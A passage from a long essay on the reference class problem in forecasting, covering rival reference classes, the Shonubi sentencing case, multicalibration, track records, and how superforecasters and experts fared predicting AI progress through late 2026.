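Bayes' rule doesn't remove the difficulty. The odds that a random attendee paid are 1 to 99. Being a former scout multiplies them by 891, and being Canadian multiplies them by 198. If the two facts were independent evidence, the odds that Alfred paid would be 1,782 to 1, and the chance that he didn't would be 0.06%, far below all three original figures. But perhaps Canadian scouts, unlike other scouts, usually sneak into rodeos. Only data on other Canadian scouts could rule this out, and there are none.

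(The exact head counts happen to give Alfred away. The 9 scouts and 2 Canadians who paid add up to 11, but only 10 people paid, so someone appears in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. Forecasters usually have just the percentages.)

### Three rules and their exceptions

John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any person or event has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) reviews the main attempts to choose among them.

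Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that we use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics, and this often works well. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, but all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not. The narrower class of Black men without uniforms included no attendants.

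Reichenbach's rule can't help with Alfred, because scouts and Canadians overlap and neither is the narrower class. For such cases Reichenbach thought we should draw no conclusion until we learn more about the overlap. This is sensible when somebody can collect the data, but a forecaster often has to give a number anyway.

The two halves of the rule also conflict. For a 10% death rate, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points in a class of 10,000 people, but about 7 in a class of 20. The narrowest possible class contains only the case itself and has no statistics. Shrinkage moves a small class's estimated rate toward that of a larger class containing it, as with the baseball players, but it doesn't determine which larger class to use.

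Wesley Salmon added that only relevant properties should narrow the class. Within a class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Salmon's example is William Smith, a 40-year-old American who smokes heavily and wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. His smoking is relevant to this, but the color of his car presumably isn't. Salmon recommended using the broadest *homogeneous* class, meaning the broadest one that no relevant property divides further, so that data isn't discarded by dividing the class on irrelevant properties.

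But nobody can verify that a class is homogeneous. Roth and Tolbert point out that this would mean checking every possible way of dividing the class, which finite data can't do. Even 20 people can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and most of those splits will show some difference in the rate by chance. Somebody has to decide which properties to check, and that takes a theory of what causes the outcome. Salmon partly allowed for this by distinguishing classes that are homogeneous as far as anyone knows from classes that really are.

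### How much heroin did Charles Shonubi carry?

The choice of class had serious consequences in *United States v. Shonubi*. On December 10, 1991, officers at New York's John F. Kennedy Airport caught Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen, with 427.7 grams of heroin. Evidence at his trial showed that he had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips. His sentence depended on the total amount of heroin from all eight trips, but nobody had weighed the first seven loads.

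The trial court first multiplied 427.7 grams by eight to get about 3.4 kilograms. In effect, it used a reference class of one trip. The judgment was overturned because the law required "specific evidence" of the amount. The next estimate used the loads of 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips.

The court could have chosen a reference class other than those 117 smugglers, such as all smugglers caught at Kennedy, all Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or smugglers in general. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and toll collectors carry almost no heroin. That class is easy to dismiss because the court already knew he was smuggling on these trips, but choosing among the others is harder.

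All of these classes include only smugglers who were caught, but Shonubi got through on his first seven trips. A better choice of nationality or airport wouldn't fix this. If officers are more likely to find large loads, the 117 loads were larger on average than the loads they missed, and the estimate was too high. If smugglers carry more as they gain experience, multiplying the last load by eight also overestimated the total.

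The appeals court rejected the second estimate too and ordered a sentence based on the 427.7 grams alone. That figure almost certainly underestimates the total amount of heroin, because it counts none from seven smuggling trips. The ruling makes more sense as a rule about what the government must prove before it can lengthen someone's sentence.

### Choosing a class by model selection

Shonubi's case prompted a statistical proposal. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, previewed a practical solution for the courts. As Buchholz explains it, Cheng treats the choice of a class as a choice between statistical models. Each property that might define the class becomes a variable, so a model with more variables corresponds to a narrower class. Adding variables always improves the fit to past data, even if they are irrelevant, so Cheng recommends a measure that penalizes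 them, such as the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L.

Here p is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and L is the probability of the data under the model. The preferred model has the lowest AIC.

Suppose 12 of 50 men (24%) and 8 of 50 women (16%) suffer some outcome. A model with one rate for everybody has an AIC of 102.1, and a model with separate rates for men and women has an AIC of 103.1. The lower AIC is better, so everyone stays in one class, because the difference between the sexes could easily be chance. With 1,000 people and the same percentages, the AIC is 1,002.8 for one rate and 994.8 for separate rates, so two classes are better. The choice of class therefore depends on how much data there is, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict well but odd if there is supposed to be one correct class.

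The criterion can compare only models of the same data. With records of 117 Nigerians at one airport, a court could check whether age predicts the size of the load, but not whether Nigerians carry more than other people. Buchholz objects that the method also fails when there are relatively few cases and each has a great many properties. A model that uses all the relevant properties will then fit chance features of the sample, and a simpler one will omit relevant properties.

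Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replied to Cheng with a similar proposal, which is to start with every available property and let a statistical method discard the irrelevant ones or give them less weight. Franklin introduces the problem with Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, but Republicans usually are not. With records of enough Republican Quakers, either method could estimate how many were pacifists, but neither could help much with Alfred's case.

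### Hájek's argument that every theory of probability has the problem

The discussion so far assumes that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem.

The classical interpretation divides probability equally among the possible cases, so the answer depends on how we list them. If the cases are that Alfred paid or didn't pay, the chance that he didn't is a half. If they are that he paid in cash, paid by check or didn't pay, it is a third. On the logical interpretation, probability is how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, which depends on what we include as evidence and how we describe it. On the propensity interpretation, probability is the tendency of some arrangement to produce an outcome, so we have to specify the arrangement,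 such as a rodeo that admits scouts or one that admits Canadians.

Subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, and someone can be 40% confident that Alfred didn't pay without being inconsistent. Hájek calls accounts that stop here "no-theory" theories, because they don't make clear why that 40% should guide anybody's actions. If we add that beliefs should match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies, and so we have to choose a reference class again.

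Hájek's remedy is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance that Alfred didn't pay is 10% given that he is a former scout and 33% given that he is Canadian, and the two statements don't conflict. This seems right, but as Hájek concedes, we still don't know which of them to act on.

Höltgen (2026) gives a more practical answer in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*. On this view, every probability comes from a method that simplifies the case and then predicts from the simplified version. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, they had presumably described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. Other doctors might have described her differently and given another number. For Höltgen, there is no single right class, and the useful question is whether a method is calibrated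 on the sets of events that somebody cares about, meaning that its predictions for each set add up to the number of events that happen.

This suits an insurance company well, but it has two limits. First, each of Alfred's three rates is perfectly calibrated on its own class, so calibration alone can't choose between them. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related point about risk scores calibrated within groups of people. Calibration doesn't tell us what a score means for one individual when we can't find the right class for that person, and if we could find it, we could look up the answer and wouldn't need calibration.

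The second limit matters more when most of the value or harm comes from a single case. Höltgen proves that someone with calibrated forecasts can correctly predict the total benefit from their decisions, but the proof assumes the forecasts are calibrated within each set of events that have the same stakes. Decisions about carrying an umbrella fit this assumption, because one wet day is about as bad as another. If no other event has similar stakes, the set has only one member. That event either happens or doesn't, so only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be calibrated. Höltgen shows that roughly equal stakes are enough for a rough prediction of the total, but few decisions have stakes close to those of a pandemic.

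### Using disagreements to find errors

Roth and Tolbert agree that data can't settle Alfred's case, but they argue that the problem shrinks when somebody makes many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether a patient will return within 12 weeks. In every class the staff thought to check, such as men, diabetics and people over 70, each model's average prediction matches the share who returned. Passing all such checks is called *multicalibration*, and statisticians can adjust a model to achieve it for any list of classes that aren't too rare. The two models still often give the same patient very different numbers, so the hospital has to decide which to trust.

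Roth and Tolbert's procedure, which comes from earlier work by Roth and others, turns the disagreement into a new reference class. With invented numbers for 10,000 patients, it works like this:

1. Pick out the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than some tolerance, say 5 percentage points. Suppose there are 1,800.
2. Separate those to whom model A gives the higher number (1,000) from those to whom model B does (800), and take the larger group.
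3. Compare the average predictions in that group. If A's is 30% and B's is 10%, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the true rate is.
4. Count how many of the 1,000 returned. If 280 did, A is 2 points too high and B is 18 points too low, so add 18 points to each of B's predictions in this group.
5. Start again with the corrected models, and stop when they disagree about few enough patients.

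The correction in step 4 always lowers (improves) the Brier score. Within the group, the score falls by the square of the correction, here 0.18² = 0.0324. The group contains a tenth of the patients, so B's overall score falls by 0.00324. Each round lowers one model's score by at least some minimum amount, and a Brier score can't go below zero, so the process must end, and it can do so only when the models almost agree.

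The resulting theorem covers any two models, however they work. With enough randomly drawn cases, the procedure will very probably produce two new models that are at least as accurate as the old ones and rarely differ by more than the tolerance. For example, if both models start with a Brier score of 0.1 or better, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that the new models will be within 5 points of each other for 95% of patients, Roth and Tolbert's formula gives about 800 rounds and 34,000 data points. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so these figures show only the rough scale. Neither figure grows with the number of facts recorded about each patient, even though every extra fact creates new possible classes.

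This is good news for hospitals and insurers, and less so for anyone worried about rare events. If an event has a base rate of 0.1%, a tolerance of 5 points is useless, because models that give 0.1% and 4% already count as agreeing. With a tolerance of 0.1 points and a starting Brier score of 0.001, the same formula gives about 3 billion data points. (It is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer might be enough in practice.)

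Two models can also agree without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. If both give every patient the base rate, they never disagree, so the procedure has nothing to correct. It removes conflicts between models, but it can't add resolution that neither has.

### Why one case stays open

The hospital can correct model B because it can count what happened to 1,000 patients. A single patient's outcome couldn't settle the disagreement, because either result is compatible with both 10% and 30%. Even after the correction, the hospital knows only that about 28% of the group return. The group's record would look the same whether each patient had a 28% chance of returning or 280 were certain to return and the other 720 were certain not to.

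Buchholz is more optimistic about deep neural networks, the models behind most modern AI. They can use thousands of properties of each case, which corresponds to a very narrow class, and they learn from so many cases that the statistics are reliable. Large networks often predict new cases well even after fitting their training data perfectly, although one would expect such flexible models to fit accidents of the data and predict badly. One explanation is that the usual training method favors simple solutions and gives irrelevant properties little weight. If so, Buchholz argues, some networks come close to satisfying both Reichenbach and Salmon. His main example is image recognition.

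In a footnote, Roth and Tolbert reply that equally accurate networks often disagree about individual cases, which they call strong evidence against the idea. Buchholz wants accurate predictions from a well-justified class and doesn't claim that the class is provably correct, while Roth and Tolbert want the data to single out one answer for each person. A hospital might be satisfied with Buchholz's standard. But someone who must make one important decision, and gets 10% from one network and 30% from another, still has Alfred's problem. Buchholz also limits the claim to settings with a lot of data and admits that small changes to the input can fool some networks.

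### Why track records don't fill the gap

When the data can't settle the choice of reference class, a forecaster's track record may not tell us whether to trust their choice, because it reveals little about how well they predict rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which argues more broadly against basing policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI. Two forecasters, F and G, predict two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every probability exactly. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor say we would have to score about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, for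 a 95% chance that F comes out ahead.

The numbers are so large because G's habit affects only 1% of the forecasts and worsens its score only slightly on those. Averaged over all forecasts, F's advantage on the Brier score is about 0.0000003. The score of a single forecast typically varies by about 0.3, depending on the event and on luck. The average score over N forecasts varies by 0.3/√N, so the advantage can be detected only when √N reaches about a million, or N about a trillion. On the logarithmic score the advantage is about 0.000025, and the same reasoning gives an N of somewhat more than a hundred million.

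A long enough track record can reveal this kind of overestimation if F and G forecast the same events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect it from a track record, but much of the difficulty comes from giving F and G different events. If the events are the same, F and G get identical scores wherever they agree, so the luck on those events cancels out. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough with either score. If the questions included only events to which F gives less than 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. G's forecasts would imply that 10 of those events happen and F's about 5, so we could count how many did.

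But those 1,000 rare events must be relevant to the one we care about. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections is almost no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. A track record is a kind of base rate, and using it requires a reference class of similar questions. The same problem arises when a forecaster with a fine record on floods and bank failures gives a probability for something that has never happened.

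### When data can settle a dispute

These results suggest that settling the choice between two reference classes first requires enough cases. Suppose one class implies a rate of 10% for some type of event, another implies 20%, and the true rate is 10%. If the event happens in a given case, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first class is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Multiplying the ratios for about 80 cases will typically give odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct class. The table gives the number of cases needed for other pairs of rates.

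| Correct rate | Rival rate | Cases needed for odds of about 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 8 |
| 10% | 20% | 80 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 2% | 960 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,700 |

Data can settle the choice only if the rival classes also give clearly different predictions about cases that will actually occur. Two classes may give the same predictions for everyday events and differ only on the catastrophe. The epidemics Cirillo and Taleb studied come close to this, since distributions with and without a fat tail fit the record about equally well but differ greatly on the chance of something worse than the Black Death. Data on more small outbreaks would do little to decide between them.

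The outcomes must also arrive early enough to be useful. At one case a year, distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would take about a thousand years. Sometimes the rival classes imply different intermediate results, which come sooner. The coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 was a single event, but it produced new evidence every day. In February, classing the new virus with SARS, which health workers had contained, implied that cases outside China would stay few, while classing it with pandemic flu implied that they would multiply. By mid-March they had multiplied.

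Finally, the process must be stable. Höltgen calculates that if a method's forecasts are 20 points too high on average across some population, at most about 10% of random samples of 200 forecasts will show an average error below 5 points, and only 0.4% of samples of 500 will. A few hundred past forecasts can therefore expose a bad method, but only if the next cases resemble a random draw from the same population, which July temperatures in a warming climate do not. The longer outcomes take to arrive, the more likely the process is to change before there are enough of them.

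The bail decisions that Angelova and colleagues studied meet all four conditions fairly well. There were many cases, their outcomes were known early, the judges often disagreed with the algorithm, and the judges who did well kept doing well. Vesuvius does not meet all four conditions because it erupts too rarely.

The Riemann hypothesis falls in between. Suppose someone had listed 200 famous open problems in the summer of 2026. At Bergal's rate of 0.6% a year, the chance that mathematicians would solve two or more in a given month was about 0.5%. The many results in October would almost certainly have shown that the old rate no longer applied to the list, but they would not have shown how soon anyone would solve its hardest problem.

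### Comparing several classes

When data can't settle the choice, forecasters often consult more than one class. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster, asks how long the North Korean dictator Kim Jong-un will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82, but his brother died at 46. Other possible classes are dictators in general and dictators of small nuclear-armed countries who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons program. Kim is the only member of that last class. The essay argues that each class comes from a model of what matters, so the outside view always contains some inside view. Demographers, for example, think of lifespans, and political scientists of coups.

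The essay recommends considering several models instead of searching for the one correct class. When an interviewer asked Kahneman how to choose a class, he gave similar advice, which was to pick several and think harder if their statistics disagree. Disagreement is useful because it shows where the forecast depends on an unexamined assumption.

The right way to combine the classes depends on why their rates differ. If mortality tables give Kim a 1% chance of dying of natural causes in the next year, and the history of dictators suggests a 2% chance that somebody will kill him (both figures are invented), his total risk is about 3%, because these are two separate ways to die. An average would give 1.5%, less than the risk of assassination alone. Alfred's three rates are all estimates of the same probability, so adding them would make no sense, and there is no particular reason to use their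 average of 47%.

Sometimes a model makes most candidate classes irrelevant. In August 2020, when Tesla's shares cost about $1,800, the essay considered how to forecast their price six months later. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for about 90% of the previous year, which was clearly a poor guide. Other car makers were a worse guide, and few companies had ever risen as fast. But the prices of options, which give the right to buy or sell shares later at a fixed price, already implied a range for Tesla. The superforecaster recalls using option prices to do much better on such questions than people who built models from past data.

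A forecaster should also check whether the choice of class affects the decision. A government should pay for cheap precautions and should not shut down the economy for every outbreak, whether a new epidemic has a 2.6% or a 0.6% chance of becoming as intense as COVID-19. It can therefore act without settling which rate is right. For the owner of the rodeo, the choice does change the decision. If he sues only people who probably didn't pay, he will sue Alfred if he classes him as an attendee, but not if he classes him as a scout or a Canadian.

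## What forecasts of AI progress show about base rates

A forecaster in 2022 predicting how well AI would do mathematics in 2025 could start from how little AI had achieved so far or from how fast it was improving. Researchers have collected forecasts like this since 2021, and enough outcomes are now known to compare the two starting points.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is best known for its estimates of the chance of human extinction, but it also included questions about the near future. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The table, based on the institute's *What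 did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
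| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The tournament alone can't rule out that the superforecasters were just unlucky. If the four outcomes were independent, then by their forecasts, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000. But similar language models drove progress on all of these tests, so a single unexpected speed-up could explain every miss. In that case, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, or 1 in 43.

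An earlier experiment makes bad luck a less plausible explanation. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress so much that the actual scores were far into the upper tail of their predictions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a wrong reference class. The superforecasters probably expected AI to improve about as fast as most technologies do.

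The experts did better on AI, perhaps partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. On climate technology, the same tendency made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes, or 60 times.

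Advice to expect more progress than seems likely would have helped people forecasting AI but badly misled those forecasting carbon capture. Both climate technologies depend on expensive new plants, so the planning fallacy may explain why the forecasts were too optimistic. If so, the forecasters ignored the long record of large projects finishing late.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An algorithm that predicts no change will score almost perfectly on unlikely events that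 don't happen.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median forecast beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

### Extrapolating a trend

Trend extrapolation also relies on the past, but it assumes that the *rate of change* will stay the same, as in a forecast that coronavirus cases would keep doubling every four days.

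In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he forecast driverless cars' share of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The share was 0.27% in late 2024, and his forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 match a yearly doubling. He checked the trend against a Goldman Sachs analysis and considered what could break it, such as an accident that led to stricter regulation. The median expert predicted 7.3% for 2027. Mayland suspects that the experts paid too little attention to regulation and other obstacles in the physical world.

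Trend extrapolation also did well at predicting when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* recounts that in 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted this would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) says that people who extended the trend lines had long predicted 2026 or 2027. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close.

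But a forecaster has to choose which trend to extend. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the scores of a team of AI forecasters against professionals on Metaculus. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
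| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the first four scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter and, if extended, would have dropped below −30 by the spring of 2026. Instead the gap nearly closed, and the professionals' lead that summer was far from statistically significant. So in mid-2025, one set of results suggested that AI was catching up, while another suggested that it was falling behind. Choosing which trend to extend is the same kind of problem as choosing a reference class.

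### Forecasts that expected too much of AI

Some well-known forecasts about AI were much too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
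- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only successful prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance.

Five predictions are a tiny, biased sample. The site picks the most prominent claims, and those with the shortest deadlines are settled first, so the early results will tend to make the forecasters look too optimistic. Still, the predictions about radiologists and the workforce seem to have ignored evidence about how long workplaces take to adopt a technology. Musk's prediction was also wrong, even though it concerned only what AI would be able to do.

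Businesses have made the same kind of mistake about their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* used a Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare how much American businesses expected to use AI with how much they did. At first they adopted it more slowly than they expected, then briefly faster. More recently, their expectations have been about right.

According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Three of the project's staff finished in the top 41 of 413 forecasters, but each did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress.

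People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the survey as people who expected it later. This may be because the two groups made similar predictions for a single year. If so, it would take many more such surveys to tell which group has the better view of the long run.

### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that includes 339 experts and a group of superforecasters. In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In that round, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

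Mayland, who also co-authored the LEAP paper, explained his answer. When the interviewer suggested a base rate of one solution every 25 years, Mayland replied that the problems were much older than the prize. They had been open for about a century on average, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven.

The two counts give very different rates. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year. Seven problems open for a century each give one solution in 700 problem-years, or about a 0.9% chance a year of solving at least one of the six that remained. Bergal's curve for famous conjectures gives 0.6% a year for each problem, or about 3.5% for at least one of the six. The table shows what each rate implies from September 2025 onward for a solution by anyone, with or without AI.

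| Reference class | Chance of a solution by the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven problems since 2000 | 12% | 19% |
| The seven problems over a century | 3% | 4% |
| Conjectures in Bergal's data | 11% | 17% |

Mayland's count has a selection effect because the institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000. A problem solved in 1950 would not be on the list, so the years before 2000 could not contain a solution and tell us little about the rate. The interviewer's count avoids this but depends on a single event, and one event in 25 years is compatible with a yearly rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 22%. Both counts also rely on a record in which AI had played no part.

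The prize rules mattered more to Mayland. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it. For the Poincaré conjecture, the process took seven years. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have to be published by the end of 2025, so Mayland gave the 2027 date only a 2% chance. The publication deadline for the end of 2030 would be the end of 2028.

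Mayland's forecast was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He also thought very powerful AI would probably exist by 2040, and guessed that he was more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

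Going from 12% to 40% multiplies the odds by about five, which seems modest given Hassabis's remark and everything else Mayland knew about AI. Company leaders promise too much, but they also see results that nobody else has seen.

The panel was more cautious. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Mayland thought that some might not have heard Hassabis's remark, or might have given the prize rules more weight. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% among experts, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Among members of the public whose accuracy the researchers had measured elsewhere, the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on this question. The correlation was weak, but anyone who relied on track records would have leaned slightly toward the slower forecast.

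### The panel's revisions in spring 2026

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

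A well-calibrated group shouldn't be able to predict the direction of its next revision, because if it could, it should revise now. So one upward revision isn't a sign of a mistake. But after Steinhardt's experiment and the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had good reason to ask whether their initial forecasts were still too low.

The panel also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, doubling the record in 18 days. The trend implied by the median forecast was too slow, though a trend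 is still a better starting point than the latest value.

### Navier–Stokes and the two-year wait

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, which it had started working on only a week earlier. The problem asks whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, always stay smooth or can "blow up", with part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, working largely on their own for 88 hours, found a case that blows up, and that OpenAI verified the work in Lean. The computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026).

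Hassabis's estimate was therefore only a few months off, although a different company got there first. As recently as June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) had described new results that seemed to favor a more human approach.

This was probably not a fluke. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had made significant progress on the same problem with the help of language models. Williams reports that in November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. The old rates failed because they counted calendar years in which a small number of people worked on each problem. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do about 100 years of nonstop work. Much of that work was surely duplicated, but a yearly rate from the human record is still the wrong base rate for such a system.

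It would be wrong to mark the panel's 20% as a miss, however, because the question is not yet settled. The two-year wait cannot end before September 2028, and it will end later if the solution takes time to appear in a qualifying outlet. If approval takes as long as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, it will come in about 2033. (OpenAI has said that it won't claim the prize, but this may not matter, since Grigori Perelman turned down the prize for the Poincaré conjecture.)

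If neither this solution nor another gets approval by the end of 2030, the answer to the panel's question will be "no". Mayland's 40% will then get a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the panel's 20%, even though he was closer on the mathematics. If a solution gets approval in time, he will get 0.36 and the panel 0.64.

Mayland's 2% for 2027 looks excellent, because the Clay Institute's waiting period makes it almost impossible for the institute to accept an AI solution by then. But if a mathematics department had read that forecast in 2025 and decided not to think about AI until 2028, it would have made the wrong decision based on a good probability. The forecast was about when the institute would accept a solution, but the department needed to know when AI would solve such problems.

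### The Riemann hypothesis, 40 days at a time

The November 20 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, raises the same issue. The proof arrived as code without a paper, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The mathematics is settled, but the two-year wait may not start until someone writes a version that a journal can publish. Aaronson expects human mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

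Even people close to the work had not expected a proof so soon. In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic announced on August 10 that Claude had raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but added that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with a result that OpenAI released on October 6 and ends on November 16, so the decisive progress took 41 days.

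The Metaculus median of 2035 was down from the 2040s in July, and outdated forecasts may have kept it from falling further. Suppose 40 of 100 users revised their forecasts after October 6 to dates before 2030, and the other 60 left theirs at 2035 or later. The median would then lie among the old forecasts, and nobody who had recently thought about the question would agree with it. Mowshowitz assumes that the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026. Users who never revised were wrong because they ignored evidence, while those who revised and still expected to wait several years may have been unlucky.

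The superforecasters' miss is easier to excuse this time. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That was well above the base rate, since Bergal's rate for the five problems that remained after Navier–Stokes gives only about 3% for a whole year. On its own, this miss looks like bad luck, but it adds to the superforecasters' series of low forecasts about AI.

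Claude's forecast of 0.05% for 40 days, in an exchange Peter Wildeford posted on X, is harder to defend. Claude called any forecast above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The Metaculus median implies about 0.8% for 40 days if the yearly chance is constant, so even that outdated figure would be badly miscalibrated by Claude's standard.

If the 40 days ran to the end of the year, they began on November 21, the day after the announcement. In a later reply, Claude said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist, just as a neurologist should treat a referral. If a proof makes people 200 times as likely to ask (an invented figure), being asked raises the probability of a proof from 0.05% to 9%. Claude made two of the four mistakes by relying on a reference class made up almost entirely of human efforts and ignoring the evidence in the question.

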